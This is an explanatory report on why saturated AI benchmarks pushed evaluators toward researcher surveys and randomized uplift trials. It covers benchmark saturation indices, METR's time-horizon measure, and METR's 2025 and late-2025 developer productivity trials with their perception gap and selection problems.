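# Surveys of researchers and randomized uplift trials as substitutes for saturated AI benchmarks

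## Why saturated benchmarks led evaluators to surveys and trials

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare new models with older ones and with rivals, and safety evaluators use them to find out what a model cannot yet do. Both uses need tasks that the models fail. By early 2026 the best models were passing nearly everything in many of the tests evaluators had used, so evaluators began to rely more on surveys and uplift trials. In the surveys, people who work with a model estimate how much it helps them. The trials measure "uplift", the difference AI makes to what a person or team achieves, by randomly assigning people or tasks to AI or no AI and comparing the results. Both methods assess what people get done with a model, whereas benchmarks test what the model does alone.

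### How a benchmark wears out

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an exam covering subjects from history to genetics, was useful for about five years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that when MMLU came out in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, against 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately. Leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so the differences between them could be noise, and companies have stopped reporting the result. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them or rule out a capability.

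Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common this is. They collected 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly from developers' own reports and from widely cited papers, and took the top five scores on each from public leaderboards. Their saturation index sets the gap between the best and the fifth-best model against the noise in the scores:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

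Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores as fractions, and SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly the difference that chance alone would produce between two equally good models. The formula is SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n], where n is the number of test questions. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n instead of n, as ordinary sampling theory would, because otherwise the very largest test sets would have a standard error near zero and would look unsaturated however close the scores were.

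Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, which the index counts as 100 questions. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, the standard error of the gap is about 4 percentage points and R, the gap divided by that error, is about 0.5. The index is then 0.78, which counts as high saturation because that category starts at 0.7. If the fifth-best model scores only 80%, R rises to about 2.5 and the index falls to 0.002.

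On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or more. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead of its square root, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands, although the ranking from most to least saturated barely changed. "About half" is a fair summary, but the exact count of 29 is unreliable.

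Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 43% had saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated. Those with open-ended questions were no less saturated than those with multiple-choice questions. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to help either, contrary to common advice, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence is weak. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

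Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as scores bunching near a ceiling, but the index uses the highest score so far as the ceiling, so it measures only the bunching. Five models that all score about 20% can therefore get as high an index as five that all score about 95%. They call the low-scoring case stagnation and note that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice. Neither test helps someone choose between models, but the one on which every model scores about 20% is still useful for showing that a model is not dangerous.

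### Low scores as upper bounds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted safety policies built around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a fuller risk report. A developer that wants to release a model without those steps has to argue that the model falls below the threshold, which requires evidence that puts an upper bound on the model's ability.

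Evaluators could once use a low benchmark score as a simple argument that a model was safe. Suppose the danger threshold is the ability to do the whole job of a junior AI researcher, and the benchmark consists of programming tasks that any such researcher could finish in an afternoon. If a model fails most of them after evaluators have made a serious effort to get its best performance, it cannot do the job. But a model that passes every task may still be unable to do the job, which includes a great deal that the benchmark leaves out. A near-perfect score therefore doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, and evaluators can no longer use the benchmark to argue that it is safe.

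Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, did so well on the company's tests for automated research that Anthropic fell back on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model did not meet the threshold. By the autumn, that conclusion was in doubt for later models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to extensive non-public data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

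In slides on the study of 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) point out that regulators often cannot update a fixed list of benchmarks as fast as the tests become outdated. They consider a saturated test with known flaws the worst case, because a high score on it creates "false confidence that a capability question is resolved."

### The time horizon runs out of hard tasks

METR had built a measure meant to last longer than an exam like MMLU. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The scale is in hours, so it has no built-in maximum, and it allows comparisons between models years apart.

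In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt timed tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the human time at which the curve gives a one-half chance of success.

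A model's time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works unattended, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task near its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so a "two-hour task" takes a new hire two hours and may take someone who already knows the code much less.

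To place the curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The hardest tasks in the early 2026 suite took about 30 hours, and there were few of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of roughly 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The method used to calculate such an interval would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study, and a wider interval means a less precise estimate.

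Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to eight hours or to 20. When an exam saturates, scores bunch near the maximum, but in this kind of benchmark the interval widens upward because the model fails too few tasks to limit the estimate. The top of the interval was 66 hours, more than a week and a half of full-time work, so the result did not support a claim that Opus 4.6 could not do a week's programming task. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

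METR responded by making harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR estimated that the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

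The update also has tasks that no program can mark. Newsroom America describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Models can still fail these tasks, but the scores are the opinions of METR's employees, which makes the benchmark somewhat more like a staff survey.

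Two outside reanalyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that multiplying the human time by a given factor always makes a task harder by the same amount, and found that it doesn't. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. These results complicate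 setting a threshold in hours, because an upper bound depends on the horizon's value much more than on its trend.

### Whether evaluators can keep building new benchmarks

In April 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, argued that benchmarks were becoming unable to put an upper bound on AI capabilities, and that harder ones would help only for a short time. One reason was cost. If METR added 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, and wanted two human baselines (timed attempts by people) for each, it would need 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialists' time. The researcher expected that to cost upwards of a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

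A million dollars for 3,200 hours is about $310 an hour. Lee gives METR's minimum rate as $50 an hour, which would bring the total to $160,000. The million-dollar figure is a rough guess, but it is believable if specialists charge well above the minimum and METR also has to pay for failed attempts. Recruiting people may be harder than paying them. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on a task lasting several weeks, since they would have to leave their jobs to do it.

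A benchmark that takes months to build can also saturate before it is finished. Cotra puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. Cotra forecast that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on any benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, is more hopeful. According to its *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the obsolete benchmarks are those whose tasks are text-only, short, easy to grade, and done better by human experts than by models. Dropping any one of these four features leaves plenty of room for new benchmarks. Tasks can go beyond text, as in a test from a staff outing where models had to match the parts of an IKEA kit to the steps in the manual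 and the best got about 40%. Longer tasks could include long runs of strategy games, or writing a compiler as good as the ones people use. For work that is hard to grade, evaluators can use a profession's existing judges, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Tasks can also go beyond what any human has done, such as open mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check.

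On Epoch AI's podcast, two of its benchmark builders, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, addressed the objections about cost and delay. Adamczewski expected the value of knowing what AI can do to rise along with the cost of measuring it. Burnham recommended releasing a few hard samples early to check whether models already solve them, before spending half a year on the rest. He also pointed to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, which he estimated lasted about two years.

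In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model gets a program's documentation and a working copy, but no source code, and has to write a program that behaves identically. The programs can range from tiny utilities to whole operating systems, so the difficulty can increase almost without limit. Models nevertheless solved many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released, including one that Adamczewski guessed, very speculatively, would take an experienced engineer several weeks. Burnham counted this as a success because people still learn something new about AI from a benchmark that models max out on the day of release.

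Much of the disagreement seems to come from a difference in purpose. Epoch AI wants to learn what models can do, while the METR researcher wanted grounds for saying what they cannot do, which requires an upper bound on their abilities. Two of the four ways around saturation are weak for that second purpose. A model that fails at furniture diagrams may still be good at AI research, and one that fails at every open problem in mathematics may still be able to do the job of a junior researcher, who could not solve those problems either. The other two, long tasks and work that is hard to grade, fit safety thresholds better, but they bring back the expense of paid human hours and expert judges, respectively.

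### What a trial estimates and a survey asks people to guess

If evaluators have to pay for people's time and judgment anyway, they can also ask more directly what difference a model makes. Y(1) is what a person would achieve on a job with AI, and Y(0) is what the same person would achieve on the same job without it. Y might be the hours taken, or whether an experiment worked. The effect of AI on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but evaluators can observe only one of the two. If a developer fixes a bug with AI in three hours, Y(1) is three hours, but the developer can't then repeat the job without AI to find Y(0), because they already know the solution.

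An average is easier to get at. The average effect over a whole group is

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E means the average over everyone in it. Simply comparing people who use AI with people who don't will not give this number. Suppose developers use AI for easy bugs, which take an hour either way, and fix the hard ones by hand in five. The AI jobs then look five times as fast, though the AI has made no difference at all. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks studied differ from those left out. In symbols, the gap between users and non-users is the true effect on the users plus a second term, E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users], which is the difference there would have been between the two groups if nobody had used AI.

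Random assignment removes the second term, on average. When a coin toss decides who works with AI, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, and the control arm (the people or tasks without the AI) shows what the others would have averaged without it. The difference between the two averages estimates E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. Participants don't need to know or guess how much the AI helped. The estimate can still be off by chance, and the confidence interval indicates how far off it could be. If the whole interval lies near zero, the trial is evidence, as a low benchmark score used to be, that the model adds little for those users on that kind of task.

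Survey respondents know roughly what they did with AI, but to say how much it helped, they have to imagine the same week without it and estimate the difference. Averaging many answers cancels only the errors that point in different directions, so if most people overestimate the benefit, the average will be too high even in a survey of thousands. When a colleague on the Epoch AI podcast asked Adamczewski how much AI had sped up his work on benchmarks, he said everyone knew from METR's research that people seem to be pretty bad at estimating this, then guessed a factor of two.

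## METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers

The METR research that Adamczewski had in mind is a randomized trial from the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on some and forbidden on the rest. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the programmers believed afterward that it had cut their working time by 20%.

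Benchmark saturation was one reason for running the trial. In their recruitment material, Becker and colleagues told developers that measurements of how much a model speeds people up might stay informative longer than benchmark scores. Even a weak model can help someone a little, and the strongest models then were still some way from fully replacing people.

### How the trial worked

The participants were regular contributors to open-source projects, including scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour, which comes to roughly $74,000 for the 246 tasks at an average of two hours each.

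Each developer first listed work they wanted to do on their project anyway, such as bugs to fix and features to add, in pieces of two hours or less where possible. For every task they forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without. Only then did a simulated coin toss decide whether they could use AI on it. (For 25 early tasks METR used a slightly different random procedure, and leaving them out changes the result by only one percentage point.)

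Because developers defined their tasks before the random draw, they could not keep the easy ones for AI or make AI look productive by splitting one job into three small ones afterward. Their forecasts also came before the draw, so the forecast time without AI is a fair measure of difficulty for both groups of tasks.

On 136 tasks, the developers could use any AI tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI that can search and edit files and run commands, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other 110 tasks, the control arm, they could use a search engine but no generative AI. The developers chose the order of their tasks and finished each one by submitting a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code that another contributor usually reviews.

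The developers reported how many minutes they actively worked on each task before and after the first review. If a reviewer took three days to reply and the corrections then took 20 minutes, the developer added only the 20 minutes. The trial's main outcome was therefore also self-reported, but the developers did not have to imagine doing the same task under other conditions, and METR could check their times against screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, Becker and colleagues found a slowdown of 25% using the length of the recordings and 24% using the developers' own figures.

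### From task times to a percentage

The trial estimates the percentage change in time when developers may use AI:

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

A value of −50% means that tasks take half as long with AI, and +100% means that they take twice as long. To estimate S, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the forecast time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β is the average difference in log time between the two conditions for tasks with the same forecast time. The fractional change in time is S = e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.174. Working in logarithms treats the effect as proportional, so a 19% slowdown adds about 11 minutes to a 60-minute task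 and 38 minutes to a 200-minute task. It also keeps a few very long tasks from dominating the result.

Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a slowdown of 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI were a little harder. The developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the control tasks. The regression adjusts for this difference and gives a slowdown of 19%. Three other versions of the regression gave similar slowdowns.

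### Slower, but convinced of being faster

METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown as +2% to +39%. The table compares the result with what various people expected and applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
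| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes (interval 102 to 139) |

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, a typical developer using AI would spend 119 minutes and believe that AI had cut the time to about 80. The difference between the reported and the measured speedup, called the perception gap, is 39 percentage points here. A survey of the same 16 people would have got both the direction and the size of the effect wrong.

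The figure of 20% comes from one exit survey question, which asked developers how much AI had changed the time they spent across all their tasks. They entered 2 if it had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if twice as slow, and 1 if it had made no difference. Becker and colleagues averaged the answers, giving more weight to developers who had done more tasks. Exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, so some developers were recalling work they had done weeks earlier.

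METR has more confidence in the perception gap than in the slowdown. METR (2025) explained in a post about presenting surprising results that the interval for the slowdown comes close to zero but is far from what the developers forecast and believed. If the true slowdown were only 2%, the 100-minute task would take 102 minutes, and the developer's belief would still be off by 22 minutes. METR also thought the gap was more likely than the exact percentage to carry over to other settings. It considered leading with the gap for these reasons, but decided that this would play down a slowdown it had measured.

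The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. They could also tell to some extent where AI would help. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where the developers expected AI to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. So a survey might correctly identify which tasks benefit most from AI even if its average estimate of the benefit is badly wrong.

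### Which explanations survived

The perception gap may explain how AI slowed developers down even though they were free not to use it. Developers who noticed the slowdown could have stopped using AI, which should have kept the effect close to zero at worst. But people who believe a tool is saving them time have no reason to stop using it.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, including that over-optimism, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, mixed or no evidence for ten, and evidence against six. They call this analysis speculative because each subgroup has so few tasks, and the five are better read as plausible contributors than as a breakdown of the 19%.

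A second likely cause of the slowdown was how well the developers knew the code. The slowdown was larger on kinds of tasks they had done many times and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One developer working with an unfamiliar feature of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of a project, saw "no way agent mode can do better than me."

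The size of the projects also seems to have mattered. Developers reported that the AI performed poorly on large files and sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code. Much of what they knew about their projects was also unwritten, for instance that a strange-looking line had to stay because older software depended on it. The AI had no access to this knowledge, and one developer compared it to a new contributor.

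The last of the five was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the recordings of tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than they did without AI, and a larger share prompting, reviewing and waiting. They also idled somewhat more.

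One of the ten unclear causes is that AI may have led developers to do more than the task required. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, but a difference that large could easily be chance, and longer code is not necessarily more useful. Developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were also slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against this explanation. Some developers may also have accepted working more slowly because using AI was more comfortable. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort," and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Measuring time would miss this benefit, but the benefit would not explain why developers thought they were faster.

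The six causes that Becker and colleagues considered unlikely are mostly ways in which the experiment itself might have gone wrong:

- Cursor was new to many participants, but those who used a comparable editor in both conditions were still 24% slower with AI.
- Developers used AI against the rules in 3 of 54 recorded control tasks, which is too few to matter much.
- Some tasks never got finished, but developers who completed everything they had committed to showed a slowdown of 21%.
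- About 12% of tasks had not gone through review by the end, so METR had to fill in the time for corrections. Even extreme assumptions about those missing times left a slowdown of between 14% and 23%.

The other two were the choice of statistical method and the use of outdated models. Alternative methods gave similar results, and most developers used models that were among the best available at the time.

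### The main objections

METR randomized tasks rather than people, which makes good use of a small group of 16 developers because each serves as their own comparison. But the confidence interval comes from a regression that treats each of the 246 tasks as a separate observation, so it mainly reflects chance in how those tasks turned out. A different 16 developers might have given a different result. Three quarters of the participants appeared to be slower with AI and the rest faster, but these individual estimates are very rough because each person did only about 15 tasks. Becker and colleagues write that they do not claim that their developers represent most software work or that AI fails to speed up most programmers.

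Because each developer worked both with and without AI, one task could also affect another. If a developer did the tasks without AI in the morning, when fresh, and the AI tasks in the evening, when tired, AI would look slower than it is. None of the developers reported doing this, but METR could not rule it out because they chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI.

Critics have focused more on the participants' lack of practice with Cursor. Nearly all of them had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor before, and METR's training was part of a 30-minute introductory call. If Cursor takes months to learn, the trial measured how much learning it slows developers down. Becker and colleagues replied that people who already knew Cursor were slowed down about as much as beginners. The slowdown also didn't change meaningfully when they left out each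 developer's first eight AI tasks, or with experience up to about 50 hours. The one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI. That might reflect skill with the tool, chance, or a decline in the developer's ability to work without AI.

These comparisons are evidence against a short learning curve but can't rule out a long one, because almost no one in the trial had enough experience to show it. In the revised paper, Becker and colleagues say that much more experience could plausibly produce a speedup. This objection affects how to interpret the slowdown but matters much less for the perception gap, since developers who were still learning Cursor should not have believed it was already saving them a fifth of their time.

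There is little disagreement that the developers knew their code unusually well. METR chose such developers deliberately, because earlier research had covered highly skilled people less, and it lists familiarity among its five explanations for the slowdown. The trial's result is compatible with large speedups from AI on small new projects or in code that the programmer has never seen.

Paying by the hour may have mattered too, because it gave developers no reason to hurry while the AI was generating code. METR considered a bonus for each completed task, but thought it might encourage developers to split up tasks or submit worse work. It expected hourly pay to have little effect on how they worked.

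One participant, Philipp Burckhardt, found it hard to judge how AI had affected the work. In a blog post that Fortune quoted, Burckhardt wanted to believe that AI had not hurt productivity, but conceded that it may have helped less than expected or "maybe even hampered my efforts." The trial used recordings and task times to measure the effect because participants could not determine it from memory.

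### Why earlier experiments found gains

Most earlier experiments had found that AI makes programmers faster. In the best known, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. In 2022 they recruited 95 freelancers and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Among those who finished, the group with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the group without it 161, a reduction of 55.8% (confidence interval 21% to 89%).

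The version of Copilot in that experiment ran on Codex, an OpenAI model much weaker than the Claude models in METR's trial. Since the weaker AI was associated with the larger gain, the difference probably lies in the people and the work. The freelancers started from a short template, so nobody had years of knowledge that the AI lacked. A web server is a standard exercise, and similar programs probably appeared many times in the model's training data. The freelancers only had to pass 12 automatic tests, which they could see, while METR's developers had to satisfy colleagues with strict standards for style, documentation and tests. Pay may also have contributed, since the freelancers earned up to $160 for finishing within half an hour and as little as $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

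Working in an existing codebase does not by itself make AI a hindrance. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) reports an experiment in which students worked on existing programs. With Copilot, they completed the first task in 34.9% less time, about 14 minutes instead of 21, and passed more of the automatic tests. This fits the idea that a programmer's expertise makes a large difference, although the tasks were also much shorter than METR's.

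Experiments in companies are closer to METR's setting. Cui and colleagues found a 26% rise in output across three field experiments with professional developers. According to Becker and colleagues, these developers were also experienced and knew their code well, so the choice of people can't fully account for the different result. The outcome measure might explain it. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which can increase when people split the same work into smaller pieces, while METR timed tasks that the developers had defined in advance. The studies also differ in who ran them. Peng and colleagues included employees of Microsoft and GitHub, which sells Copilot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, identifies METR's trial as the first independent randomized trial in the evidence it covers.

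The earlier work also complicates the perception gap, because the freelancers in Peng and colleagues' experiment underestimated the benefit of Copilot. Their average estimate of the productivity gain was 35%. Taken literally, that would mean about 26% less time, but the real saving was more than twice as large. The control group, which had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, also guessed 35% on average, so using the tool for an hour or so had apparently taught the others very little about how much time it saved. One student in the later experiment seems to have overestimated the benefit, reporting being four or five times more productive with Copilot, while the average student was about one and a half times as fast.

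Self-reports were therefore inaccurate in both trials, but the errors were not always in the same direction. METR's result is a reason to doubt a reported speedup, and perhaps to suspect that it is too high, but subtracting 39 percentage points from the answers to another survey, such as METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, would not give the true speedup.

### A result about early-2025 tools

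The 19% slowdown applies to AI tools from the first half of 2025, and developers did most of the tasks in February and March. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 came out roughly a year later. Even during the trial, Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for some of the same projects, though it usually left out documentation or tests or broke the project's style rules. They thought further progress might soon produce a real speedup in the same setting.

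METR no longer treats its early-2025 estimate as a guide to current tools. In February 2026, it wrote that developers were probably getting more of a speedup from AI than that estimate suggested. It had trouble measuring the change because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

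## METR's late-2025 repeat and why its estimate was unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to track how AI's effect on programmers changed as the tools improved. The raw results suggested a speedup, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) warns that they are an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping.

The procedure was essentially the same as in the first trial. Ten of the original 16 developers came back, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, over three times as many tasks as in the first trial. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

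The tools had also changed, as many open-source developers began using coding agents during 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (a newer product than the Codex model behind the original Copilot). A programmer describes a job to an agent in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs tests by itself, sometimes for an hour or more.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Time for a 100-minute task |
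|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The earlier +19% comes from all 16 developers and the new −18% from only the ten who agreed to do without AI again, so the change is not a reversal within one group of people. The small effect among the newcomers is a little odd, because the first trial had suggested that AI helps least in large, old projects that the developer knows well, and one might have expected newer and smaller projects to show the bigger gain. With intervals this wide, though, the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

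Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts claiming that METR had now measured an 18% productivity boost. METR had said that its data were too compromised to use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) does describe the new data as suggesting "material acceleration," but METR based its belief in a larger speedup partly on conversations with participants and called the data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

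### The developers and tasks that went missing

A growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. One participant in the first trial, invited back, was "torn" between helping with the research and enjoying AI too much to give it up. Developers who expect the most from AI have the most to lose by joining, so they are the most likely to stay away. Lower pay probably made this worse, since it compensated them less for the slower hours without AI. METR concluded from its interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and the pay cut a lesser one. Both changed at the same time, so the trial itself can't separate their effects.

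Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said in a METR survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Submitting such a task meant an even chance of having to do it by hand, so it would take 11 hours on average, compared with two if the developer kept it out of the trial and used AI.

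Some task selection had also occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalled leaving out tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The same developer left out large, open-ended new projects because they were hard to describe neatly, though AI might have helped more with those. The 19% slowdown may therefore also have been somewhat too pessimistic, even for early-2025 tools.

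Withholding tasks can make a trial greatly understate the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. With AI, the ten take 6 × 95 + 4 × 40 = 730 minutes instead of 1,000, a saving of 27%. If the developer withholds the four tasks where AI helps most, the trial's estimate will be 5%. Adding more tasks like the six submitted would narrow the confidence interval around 5% but would not bring the estimate closer to 27%.

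For tasks of equal length, the general relation is

true saving = (1 − w) × saving on submitted tasks + w × saving on withheld tasks

where w is the share of tasks withheld. In the example w is 0.4. A trial measures only the saving on submitted tasks, which leaves two unknowns. METR's survey does not supply w, because it counted developers who had held back some tasks, and a developer who keeps back one task in 20 counts the same as one who keeps back half.

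If developers withhold tasks before random assignment, the trial still gives a fair estimate for the remaining tasks, but those are no longer typical of the developers' work. Abandoning tasks after assignment is worse because it makes the AI and no-AI groups no longer comparable. Some developers were less likely to finish a task once they knew they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If developers drop the most laborious of them, the average time without AI falls, and AI looks less useful than it is.

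### Timing work with several agents

Many developers who used agents worked on something unrelated while they waited, which made it difficult to record the active time spent on each task.

Suppose a developer spends five minutes giving an agent task A, works on task B for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and takes ten minutes to check the result. Task A has taken 15 minutes of the developer's attention and 55 minutes on the clock. Reporting 55 minutes makes AI look slow, because the developer spent 40 of them on B, but reporting 15 ignores any time the interruptions added to B. METR found that developers who worked this way had trouble saying how long a task had taken, which made the trial's main outcome measure unreliable for them. It considered this problem less severe than the people and tasks missing from the trial.

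Agents also changed the work. Some developers chose different kinds of tasks to suit agents' strengths. Others said the finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in code quality or in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. A difference in completion time is less informative if the finished work also differs.

### Why METR called its estimate a lower bound

METR thinks the true speedup for these developers is probably at least as large as its figures. This assumes that developers have some idea of where AI helps them. If they had no idea, the tasks they withheld would be much like the ones they submitted, and leaving them out would cause little bias. The first trial gives this assumption some support, because developers in it could partly tell which tasks AI would speed up.

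An outside reanalysis supports this. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, pooled the two groups and found that tasks took 6% less time with AI. TFD also split the tasks by the forecasts developers made before randomization. The estimated speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. In a separate model that let the effect vary by developer, the largest individual speedup was 25%.

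TFD also roughly estimates what the trial may have missed, assuming that half the sample was absent and resembled the high end of what METR observed. The difference between the two kinds of task is 7 percentage points, so the missing tasks get a speedup of 6 + 7 = 13%, and averaging that with the observed 6% gives 9.5%. The same step applied to the fastest developer's 25% gives 28.5%. These two results average 19%, and TFD, using unrounded figures, reports 20%.

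That 20% should not be taken as a corrected result, and TFD does not present it as one. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimenting because it produced a bigger contrast, and the analysis gives no confidence intervals. Assuming that half the sample is missing is also probably too much, since METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. On the other hand, the time savings on the missing tasks may be far larger than any in the data. For example, AI saves 90% of the time on a job that takes two hours with it and 20 without, and reweighting the submitted tasks could not reveal that saving.

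The other faults give less reason to treat the estimate as a lower bound. Unfinished control tasks probably hide some of the benefit of AI, but timing errors and differences in quality could bias the estimate in either direction. If developers using AI wrote fewer tests, for example, part of the measured speedup is work they skipped. METR's claim is best read as a judgment that selection outweighs the other faults.

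### Estimating the unaided time from transcripts

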